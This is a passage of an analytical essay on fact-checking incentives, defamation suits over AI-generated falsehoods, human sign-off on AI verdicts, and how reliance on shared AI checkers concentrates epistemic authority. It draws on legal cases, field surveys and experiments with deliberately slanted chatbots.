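If a chatbot makes the false accusation in private conversations, d might be 1%, and the $200 check is then worth only $12. But an AI company can spread the cost of an improvement over millions of answers, so some checks that no newspaper could afford would still be worth the money. L covers only the publisher's losses, so it leaves out the harm done if readers vote for the wrong treasurer because of the story.

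### When readers reward mistakes

An error can also make money. If B is the extra revenue from a false story that readers enjoy, a check that prevents the error also loses B, and the condition becomes

c < Δp × (d × L − B)

In the paving example, d × L is $10,000. If the false story brings in $12,000, the right-hand side is negative, and the paper would do better not to check even if checking were free.

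Economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that newspapers can have a motive to mislead even when readers want only the truth. In their model, high-quality newspapers always learn the truth, while ordinary ones sometimes get it wrong. Readers can't tell which kind they're reading, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. This is sensible because a report that contradicts a well-founded belief is more likely to be mistaken.

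Suppose readers are 70% sure that crime rose last year, half of all papers are high-quality, and ordinary papers get the answer right 80% of the time. A high-quality paper has a 70% chance of reporting a rise, and an honest ordinary paper has a 62% chance (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If a paper reports a rise, readers therefore put the chance that it is high-quality at 0.70/(0.70 + 0.62), or 53%. If it reports no rise, they put the chance at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.38), or 44%.

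An ordinary newspaper whose reporters find no rise has a 63% chance of being right, but it would look better if it printed the opposite. The possibility that readers will later learn the truth discourages it from doing so. If they learn it was wrong, its standing falls to zero, because a high-quality newspaper wouldn't have made the mistake. If they learn it was right, its standing rises to 56%. With these numbers, the newspaper benefits from honesty only if readers have at least a 38% chance of learning the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, since one outlet may expose another's mistakes, but a county with one newspaper lacks that protection.

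The model is relevant to a common argument for leaving AI checkers to the market. In *Fact Checking in the Age of AI*, the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that users will notice a chatbot's political slant, share screenshots of it and switch to a competitor. But users with mistaken beliefs about crime may see slant in a correct answer. The institute also says people may "silo" themselves with models that reflect their own worldviews, which would reward errors that users agree with. Competition should work better when the truth is soon settled beyond dispute, as with election results or sports scores.

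### Fox News and Dominion

After the 2020 US presidential election, Fox News broadcast false claims that Dominion's voting machines had helped rig the result. Dominion sued in March 2021. Internal messages disclosed in the case showed that Fox hosts and executives privately disbelieved the claims and worried about losing viewers to rival channels. When a Fox reporter fact-checked one of Donald Trump's posts about Dominion, the host Tucker Carlson told colleagues that she should be fired.

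A Fox reporter had checked the claims, but at the time B was large and obvious, while L was uncertain and years away. Fox settled for $787.5 million in April 2023, as the trial was about to start and about 29 months after the first broadcasts. That was too late to help viewers who had believed the claims in the winter of 2020.

It may still make the next broadcaster more careful, because broadcasters now have an actual figure for L. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, has sued Fox for almost the same sum, and in April 2026 he won a decision letting the case go forward (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

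### What defamation law adds

In the United States, someone who sues over a false and damaging statement generally has to show that the publisher was at fault. A private person usually has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials have had to prove "actual malice", and courts later extended the rule to other public figures. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware court opinion, gives the Supreme Court's test, which concerns the publisher's regard for the truth more than spite: the publisher either knew that the statement was untrue or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The person suing must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require.

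In the paving story, the firm would probably need to show only negligence, while the treasurer, as a public official, would need to show actual malice. Both would struggle because the reporter had asked for the records and called both of them, which is good evidence of care even though the story was wrong. The law therefore encourages careful procedure more directly than it encourages accuracy. Tuchman partly meant this when she described newsroom routines as a defence.

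Newspapers often have a lawyer read a risky story before publication. The lawyer asks who could sue, whether the newspaper could prove each damaging statement in court, and whether a source would testify. The newspaper may then find another document, soften a sentence or cut it. This review improves the evidence behind accusations, but it doesn't help catch a wrong unemployment rate, because nobody can sue over that.

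The actual malice rule can discourage checking. A publisher that investigates, develops doubts and prints the story anyway faces a greater risk of liability than one that never investigated. Courts limit this effect by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of recklessness, but they usually don't treat ordinary laziness that way.

Verifiers can also be sued when they are right. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 20.4% of 137 organisations faced legal action over their journalism in 2025, up from 16.4% the year before, and 29.2% reported government pressure, restrictions or interference. The survey had no question about who won, so some of the legal action may have been justified. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations had budgets under $500,000. If defending a correct verdict costs $100,000, an organisation that small may stop checking claims by people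 rich enough to sue.

### The cases against AI companies

People and businesses filed at least six US defamation suits over AI output in the two years to 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. None of the cases below has yet led to a reported damages award against an AI company.

| Case | What the AI said | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|
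| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | A radio host faced an accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google (Minnesota) | The state attorney general had sued a solar company | Back in state court since January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
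| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | A publishing house ran subscription scams | Court ordered Google to stop in May 2026, and Google plans to appeal |

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit and it invented an embezzlement accusation against Walters. The court refused to dismiss the case, then ruled for OpenAI after both sides gathered evidence, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts. The judge gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice, and he had no recoverable damages.

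Misleading Riehl was unusually unlikely to cause harm. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he had seen repeated warnings about errors, already knew something about the lawsuit, and worked out within an hour and a half that the summary was false. The result is therefore of little use in predicting the outcome of a case where a resident believes a false answer and repeats it to the neighbours.

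The solar company Wolf River Electric says it lost business because of a false statement in Google's AI Overviews. Customers allegedly read there that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. One of them cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained the mistake. Wolf River says it lost $24.7 million in 2024 and has estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business. In January a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a filing deadline. That decision didn't address liability, and there seems to have been no ruling on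 the merits since.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained publicly to Google about its Bard chatbot in December 2023. He sent the company two legal letters in summer 2025 and then sued over 22 statements he says Google's AI made between August and October of that year. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit. At this stage a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win, so her decision doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

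That low standard matters because some of the allegations come from the chatbot's own output. Starbuck says it generated responses stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people like him. Google replied that he can't claim the chatbot habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on what it produced about itself. This is a good objection, since a language model can make up a user count as easily as a criminal record. Adams called the theory of deliberate design "sensational" but declined to rule it out before the two sides exchange evidence.

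Starbuck's letters are probably the more important part of the case. A public figure must show that particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, and nobody at Google reads an answer before the chatbot gives it. If only knowledge before publication counted, AI companies would almost never lose such a case. But Adams accepted that a company may become liable if the right employees learn of a falsehood, could stop it and don't. This would give companies a reason to take complaints seriously, but leave public figures with little protection against the first false answer.

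### Disclaimers and platform immunity

AI companies warn users that answers may be wrong, and in Walters these warnings helped OpenAI on two of its three grounds. Google made the same argument against Starbuck, but Judge Adams said the argument would have to wait for evidence about the warnings' wording and who saw them.

Vetrugno (2026) reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the Munich court went further and rejected the defence that users have a duty to verify, because the overview read as a complete answer and carried no visible warning. The court was not persuaded by the fact that users could click through to the sources.

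Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that disclaimers may become a weaker defence as people come to rely on AI. They are especially awkward for a fact-checker, because a company that sells verdicts for people to rely on can't easily argue that no reasonable person would take them as fact. If that argument succeeded, it would show that the product wasn't doing a verifier's job.

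Platform immunity depends on who created the statement. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what other people post, but it doesn't cover content a company creates itself, even in part. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the Hoover Institution's discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, therefore argues that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Google didn't raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, so Adams didn't have to decide whether it applied. A social network that hosts a user's screenshot of a false chatbot answer would probably still have immunity.

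German courts draw a similar distinction on different grounds. They normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused Google this protection because the overview combined material from several pages into claims that none of them made. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, the system had confused the publishers with other companies. Google faces a fine of up to about $285,000 if it repeats the claims. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) reports that Google calls them "specific and narrow errors". Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have also accepted that companies can be liable for AI output, and the Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

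### Who would pay

If an AI checker wrongly reports that the paving firm kept a double payment, the developer is the obvious party to sue, because its system wrote the sentence. A successful lawsuit could force the developer to change the system for everyone. But $24.7 million, which could ruin a small newspaper, would be a minor expense for Google.

A platform that didn't build the checker and only displays its answers might have immunity, though it could still lose users.

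A newsroom that prints the AI's verdict is as responsible for it as if a reporter had written it. American law generally treats someone who repeats a defamatory statement as responsible for it, so relying on the AI is not in itself a defence, though it could matter in deciding whether the newsroom took reasonable care. The newsroom therefore has the most to lose relative to its size, and usually the least ability to fix the model. It could ask the developer to agree by contract to cover its legal costs, but a county weekly has little bargaining power.

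Although the named editor seldom pays damages personally, they can lose their job or reputation. The treasurer can also phone the editor, but not the developer.

### Is AI output protected speech?

The R Street article argues that developers exercise editorial judgement when they write the code that creates a model, so the model's design and output are expression and deserve the highest protection under the First Amendment. On this view, a law that restricted developers or their users would violate the First Amendment, and the government should no more regulate the truthfulness of an AI's answers than that of a newspaper's editorial page.

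The comparison with newspapers doesn't support exempting AI companies from liability, because people can sue newspapers for libel despite their First Amendment protection. The article concedes that "narrow exceptions for defamation or libel may apply", and Walters, Wolf River and Starbuck all brought defamation claims. Even if courts accept the whole argument, AI companies would get only the protections newspapers have, including the actual malice rule.

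It also matters whose speech an AI answer is. A company that claims an answer as its own editorial judgement has accepted that it is the speaker. In Munich, Google argued that the content of its AI overview was not its own, according to ASIS International (2026). The court rejected this argument and also held that the statements had no free-speech protection. The court applied German law, so its ruling wouldn't bind an American judge.

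Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that US courts should hold the companies responsible because their products cause real harm. This is persuasive for false accusations against identifiable people. It would be a much weaker case for a general duty to tell the truth, because the government would then have to decide what is true about disputed subjects, and the speech argument against that is right.

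Courts will have to deal with the question outside defamation too. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### A reliable checker with nothing to lose

Suppose a public, independent audit finds that an AI checker gets 2% of its verdicts wrong. It can't be sued and loses nothing when it errs. A local editor gets 5% wrong and can be sued. If they disagree about an ordinary claim, which should a reader believe?

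On this evidence, the reader should believe the AI checker. The threat of a lawsuit may be one reason why the editor's error rate is 5% and not 10%, but the 5% already includes that effect, so the threat is not a further reason to believe the editor. For a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true, what a verifier stands to lose matters as a sign of accuracy, and a good audit is a better sign.

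An audit covers only the claims it sampled, and the developer might update the model the next day. The errors might also be concentrated where they do the most damage. If 1% of claims concern the developer and the system gets half of those wrong, those errors add only half a percentage point to its overall error rate, and a random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about ten claims about the developer. Someone who could sue, or an editor whose reputation was at risk, would have a reason to check those ten.

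Accountability also matters in itself, however accurate the checker is, because a low average error rate doesn't help the person harmed by an error. If the system wrongly accuses the paving firm, the owner needs someone who is obliged to listen, give reasons and correct the error. Compensation from an insurance fund wouldn't include an explanation of why the system made the accusation or a public admission that it was false.

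A checker with a published error rate would lose customers if that rate got worse. For routine claims, this pressure may work better than libel law, since an auditor can count errors nobody complains about. For accusations against people, it makes sense to want both the audit and somebody to sue. A newspaper could provide both by using the more accurate checker and accepting liability for its verdicts, if the newspaper's staff can tell when the checker is wrong.

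### Can the person who signs off really check?

Norway's largest newspaper, VG, uses an AI model to suggest headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day (Trattner, 2026, *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*). A second model checks the first model's work. In October, it rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms using the system. A journalist then checks the suggestion, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

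At Bergens Tidende, a regional paper in the same group, reporters write the stories and AI writes a short version of each. The paper's development editor estimates that a reporter takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to check the short version, compared with three to five minutes to write one. The editor's check adds a minute or two. About one version in ten needs a fix, mostly for clumsy grammar or a missed main point, and the paper knows of no critical mistake published this way.

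These are estimates from people who run the system, and Trattner discloses that VG's owner and Bergens Tidende help fund his research centre. But he explains convincingly that the check is quick because the reporter has just done the work and already knows what the summary should contain.

An editor who receives an AI verdict on somebody else's claim doesn't have that advantage. Reading 200 summaries a day at two minutes each takes less than seven hours, spread over a whole newsroom. Going through the evidence behind 200 unfamiliar verdicts at half an hour each would take 100 hours a day, or 12 to 13 people working full-time. A paper that has just laid off its editors won't hire that many people to check verdicts. The editor will more likely read the verdict and approve it if it sounds reasonable, much as the Washington Post's editors did with "Jimmy's World".

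Δp in the incentive condition is then close to zero, because the check determines who takes the blame for errors but doesn't prevent them. Threatening the editor with a bigger loss therefore won't make the check worthwhile. Publishers also have a legal incentive to keep up the appearance of review, since human review and editorial responsibility can exempt them from the EU's duty to label AI-written text.

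Better models could make the problem worse. Someone who finds a mistake in every tenth summary has a reason to keep reading closely. If only one summary in a thousand had a mistake, that reader might go weeks without finding one and stop looking. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), which draws on 20 media managers, describes human oversight as "increasingly under pressure".

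Fjell-Ljom, a small newspaper in the mountain town of Røros, tried AI on hundreds of stories. Its editors conclude in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026) that a good model isn't enough and that the newsroom has to control the workflow. For sign-off, that should mean giving each verdict and its evidence to someone who knows the subject and has enough time to read the evidence. A newsroom could test this by slipping a few known errors into the queue and counting how many the editor catches.

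## When reliance on AI verdicts concentrates epistemic authority

An editor who approves AI verdicts without reading the evidence publishes the system's judgement under the newspaper's name. If a thousand newspapers did this with the same system, their readers would all be relying on a single judgement that appeared to come from a thousand sources. That could still be an improvement if the system were accurate enough. The danger is that when the system is wrong, nobody may be able to get an objection heard.

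### Three conditions

A source concentrates epistemic authority, the standing to be believed without a check, when three conditions hold together:

- Deference: many people accept its verdicts without checking them.
- Weak contestability: someone who knows that a verdict is wrong can't easily prove it to the people who believed it.
- Narrow control: a small number of people can change the verdicts.

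A source can be popular without meeting any of these conditions. Some people who tag Grok are only mocking a post rather than deferring to Grok. A national weather service meets two of the conditions, because millions of people plan around forecasts that one agency issues. But anyone who gets rained on after a forecast of dry weather knows it was wrong, so the agency can't mislead people for long.

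### Trust that a source deserves

People can also be right to defer. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) argues that believing something on authority is rational if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out yourself. The authority's belief should then replace your own reasons for and against the claim rather than add to them, which Zagzebski calls the pre-emption thesis. According to a review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, even thermometers and GPS systems count as authorities in this sense, so an AI checker presumably could too.

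Some arithmetic shows why the thesis is attractive. Suppose a checker is right about 95% of true-or-false claims, a resident working alone is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. The checker is right and the resident wrong on 19% of claims (0.95 × 0.20), while the resident is right and the checker wrong on 4% (0.05 × 0.80). So when they disagree, the checker is right 83% of the time (19/23). A resident who can't tell when the checker is wrong does best by always deferring to it.

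The county treasurer in the paving story can tell. He has the bank statement, and if the checker reports that the county paid twice, he would be foolish to discard his own evidence. Jäger objects to pre-emption in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that the standard objections are even stronger for AI. A doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis ends up with a belief and no grounds for it. Lange would have users treat an AI verdict as one reason among others and hold back from deferring in four situations:

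- The claim is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

This is sensible advice for one person, but it depends on what other people do. A resident can learn that a comparable authority disagrees only if there is one that uses a different method. If the newspaper, the search engine and the chatbot all rely on the same model, they will give the same answer even when it is wrong, and the resident will have no reason to hesitate. Each person in the county could be right to defer, even if that leaves nobody to notice the mistake.

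### Two experiments with slanted chatbots

The best evidence on deference comes from *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (July 2026), for which He, Horne and Nevo built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to express left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles. Both opened with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", gave sources, and cited a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

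The 705 American participants each rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated it again. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, for four headlines each. In the second, 293 people chose one and used it throughout. The chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true. Trust changed as follows:

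| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict lowered trust in it about as much as a correct one raised it. Participants resisted somewhat more when a chatbot endorsed a false headline, but their trust in the headline still rose. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust too, whether or not the headline was true.

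Most participants recognised which way the chatbots leaned, but this mattered surprisingly little. In the first experiment, a chatbot's confirmation of a true headline raised trust less when both the headline and the chatbot were politically distant from the participant. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines. Given a choice, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. So people prefer a checker from their own side, but one from the other side can also change their minds. A company that slanted its checker might lose some customers who disagree with its politics but still influence those who stay.

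The experiments don't show that people would believe a chatbot that lied for its party. Both chatbots used professional fact-checks, and their slant affected sources and wording more than verdicts. Participants had to consult a chatbot about every headline, rated the headline again straight afterwards, and risked nothing by believing the answer. Nobody rated the headlines twice without consulting a chatbot in between, so part of the change in ratings may come from being asked again. But that can't explain why trust rose after "True" verdicts and fell after "False" ones.

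Participants also kept some of their own judgement. They moved an average of one point on a five-point scale, which looks more like adding the AI's verdict to their own reasons, as in Lange's account, than replacing those reasons with it, as in Zagzebski's. But they gave wrong verdicts nearly as much weight as right ones, even though they could click on sources and ask unlimited questions.

An older experiment was less encouraging for AI. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search. ChatGPT rejected 90% of the false headlines, but it confirmed only 15% of the true ones, called 20% of them false and was unsure about the rest.

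The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change it in the group that had to read them. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

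The 2026 chatbots could search the web, which He and colleagues give as one reason for the difference, along with newer headlines and live conversation instead of screenshots. The old result is therefore a poor guide to what people would learn from a current system. But wrong verdicts misled people in both studies, and better accuracy makes them rarer, not easier to spot.

### Five newspapers or one model

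Suppose five newspapers each check the same claims independently, and each gets 10% wrong. A majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Suppose five newspapers check the same claims independently, and each gets 10% of them wrong. A majority of the newspapers will be wrong on about 0.9% of claims. If all five instead rely on the same AI model, which gets only 5% wrong, each newspaper halves its error rate, but the majority is now wrong on 5% of claims, almost six times as often as before.

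| | Five independent newspapers | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong for someone who reads one newspaper | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong for someone who believes the majority | 0.9% | 5% |
| Wrong in all five newspapers | 0.001% | 5% |

Most people don't compare five newspapers, so the typical reader is better off with the shared model. But that reader also loses a less visible safeguard. When the newspapers worked independently, at least one had nearly always got the story right and could expose the others' mistakes. Every mistake the shared model makes appears in all five, so any correction has to come from outside.

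Real newspapers were never this independent. They copied stories from news agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters and, as the German research mentioned earlier found, repeated the agencies' mistakes. Suppose the five newspapers print the same agency copy for half of all claims, with a 10% error rate, and check the other half themselves. The majority is then wrong on 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.86%, or about 5.4% of claims, slightly more than with the shared model. If newspapers copied more than 45% of claims, the model would be an improvement even for careful readers who compare newspapers.

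Nobody has measured the share for checkable claims, and it must vary a lot by subject. Newspapers in different states would have carried the same agency's foreign news, while a story about a county road would have come from a local reporter. The argument from independence is therefore weakest for national and international news, where people are most likely to ask a chatbot.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

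People could get some independence back by asking several models. How much they gain depends on whether the models fail on the same claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the checkers accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the weaker checker also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, 5% get past both, and consulting the weaker checker exposes none of the better one's mistakes.

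Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example, these values would give shared errors of 2.9% and 2.2%, so mixing families helps, but the lower figure is still more than four times the figure for independent checkers. In the study's actual data, mixing families helped little or not at all. Shared errors were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one type of classifier, and 8.4% and 8.9% with another. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they were related.

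Larger groups of models have the same difficulty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI judges label about 1,000 items and found an average error correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. The answer key may have been wrong for some of those items, which would make the judges look more alike than they are. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

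More accurate models also tend to make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and also for pairs of accurate models from different companies. Accurate models may overlap more partly because they miss only the hard questions, which often have one tempting wrong answer.

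People fall for tempting answers too, so AI errors should be compared with human ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does this for forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is different from fact-checking, though, and no equivalent figure seems to exist for newsrooms.

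The closest test on fact-checking itself is *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), which gave fairly small open models 300 real claims with fixed evidence. In one arrangement, some models proposed quotations for and against a claim and another model audited them. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make its verdicts more accurate, or more independent of the verdicts a single model reached alone.

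Agreement between models is still useful evidence. GauntletScore's models were nearly always right when two of them were confident that a document supported a claim. But agreement among three chatbots is much weaker evidence than agreement among three witnesses who have never met, and a user may not see the difference.

### Who can change the answers

xAI's Grok provides the best-documented cases of a company changing a chatbot's answers on political subjects. One was the instruction in February 2025 to ignore certain sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. That May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and started publishing them.

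In July 2025, Musk publicly called one of Grok's answers idiotic and promised to fix it. A user had received the answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. By the next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates. Both answers are matters of opinion, but the owner of a fact-checking system could change its answers to factual questions in the same way.

Newspaper owners have always interfered with their papers too, but an owner who wanted a false story in print usually needed a reporter to write it and editors to pass it, and any of them could refuse, resign or tell a rival. One person may be able to change a chatbot's instructions in a few minutes, and the change affects every user at once. xAI attributed both the February and May changes to somebody acting without permission. If that is true, making a change took even fewer people than the company intended.

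Outsiders caught these changes because the instructions were visible or the results were absurd. If a company used training to make its model slightly more lenient towards one party, there would be no visible instruction. Researchers could still detect the change if they had recorded the model's answers beforehand and then asked the same questions again.

Companies also exercise control by deciding who gets access and which subjects deserve effort. Bélair-Gagnon (2026) points out in *The Fragmentation of Truth* that a fact-checking start-up survives only as long as Meta or Google lets it use their data. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Meta's automated systems could not handle Amharic or Oromo, and calls for ethnic violence stayed up for days. This happened because the company had put its money into other languages, without anyone having to slant a verdict.

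### Governments that check facts

Governments can use the language of fact-checking to give official claims more authority. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes several Russian examples, including War on Fakes, which endorses claims that fit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismisses others as manipulation. Another is the state-sponsored Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name is easily mistaken for that of the independent International Fact-Checking Network. Fact-checkers linked to the Iranian government have pointed to AI-altered protest photos as proof that the protests were staged.

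AI makes it easier for a state to control verdicts about what is true, because a state that controls the model doesn't need to run a fact-checking site. Asmolov cites reports that Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censor questions about the war in Ukraine, and that China's DeepSeek does not answer questions about sensitive Chinese politics. Russian and Chinese models also restrict discussion of each other's politics. This evidence comes mostly from journalists' experiments, and Asmolov calls it partial. The head of the Russian news agency TASS has said that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information, but this is an interested party's claim and doesn't show what the system does.

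The Russian government has also begun drafting a ban on Western models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A Russian who could use only Russian models would face a more concentrated source than someone choosing among American ones, because the government could influence all the permitted answers and punish people who contradicted them. If every country had its own model, no single company could mislead the whole world, but the number of models in the world matters less than the number a particular person can use safely.

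### Who decides which signatures count

Provenance records raise a similar question about control. C2PA decides which certificate authorities go on its trust list, and companies on its steering committee, such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, also make AI image generators. These companies therefore help set the rules for which cameras' signatures count as evidence that a photo is real. A small camera maker that can't get a certificate from an approved authority could still sign its pictures, but readers would see a warning that the validator doesn't recognise the issuer.

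This power is narrower than control of an AI checker, because the list has no bearing on whether a caption is true. An excluded company can also persuade other validators to accept its certificates, and publishers can use IPTC's separate list. But most readers will never change a validator's default list, and they can't see which applicants C2PA turned away. Deference is very low for now because hardly any images on the web carry a record.

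Governments could try to take over this function. A law could require phones sold in a country to trust a state-run certificate authority, which would let officials sign any picture they liked. Kazakhstan tried something similar with website security in 2019, when it told residents to install a state certificate that would have let the government read their encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject it. These three companies were able to protect millions of people from their government only because they had the power to reject anyone's certificate.

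### Television networks, news agencies and Meta

Concentrated authority over news is much older than AI. In the 1970s, three television networks attracted about nine-tenths of the American prime-time audience. Most newspapers took their foreign news from a handful of agencies. More recently, Meta became the main customer for fact-checks. These cases meet the three conditions to different degrees:

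| Source | Deference | Ability to contest errors | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| American television networks, 1970s | High | Fairly good: rival networks, newspapers and a federal duty to air opposing views | Three companies with many editors |
| News agencies | High, especially among editors | Moderate: many newspapers could complain, but few rechecked the copy | A handful of agencies, some owned by newspapers |
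| Meta's fact-checking programme | Moderate | Fairly good: published articles, and appeals to the fact-checker | Meta chose whom to pay, and separate organisations chose the verdicts |
| A single dominant AI checker | Probably high | Poor if answers are private | One company |

News organizations that rely on the same source can all make the same mistake. On election night in 2000, the US television networks used exit polls and vote counts from a service they owned jointly with the Associated Press. Within about 15 minutes of one another, they announced that Al Gore had won Florida, and they withdrew the call about two hours later. Competition didn't prevent the error, because the competitors were using the same data. The error soon became obvious because votes were still coming in. A shared mistake about the cause of an old war might last for years, since there would be no incoming results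 to expose it.

Meta influenced fact-checkers mostly through funding. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* describes how money from platforms encouraged the field to expand rapidly. Many fact-checkers came to depend on Meta for much of their revenue. Meta also exempted politicians' own posts from the programme, which kept fact-checkers from rating some of the most consequential claims on the platform. But Meta didn't write the verdicts. Fact-checkers in Manila and Madrid could disagree, and if Meta stopped paying, each would still have its own staff and reputation, at least until their money ran out.

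A dominant AI checker would combine the networks' reach with the agencies' place at the start of the supply chain, and one company would both produce and pay for the verdicts. No such monopoly exists today, since several companies offer capable chatbots and their open competitors are only months behind. But the measurements of shared error suggest that the chatbots differ less than the number of companies implies.

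### Is automated fact-checking good for the public?

Thwaites and Watkins (2023), in *The Future of Fact-Checking*, argue that careful use of automated fact-checkers is likely to be "a profound social good". They start by asking what is wrong with misinformation. Physical harm can't be the whole answer, because true claims can also lead people to hurt themselves or others. They identify two other harms:

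- It defeats people's own aims. A father who reads that seat belts endanger children stops his children from wearing them. He wants to protect them, and the falsehood makes him do the opposite.
- It helps the powerful exploit people who trust them. Donald Trump's supporters donated more than $250 million after he falsely told them that the 2020 election had been stolen.

Human fact-checkers often reach such claims after thousands of people have read them, and their independence did not help the father, who never received a warning. A system that flags these claims within seconds could prevent much of the damage, and worries about concentration shouldn't obscure that benefit.

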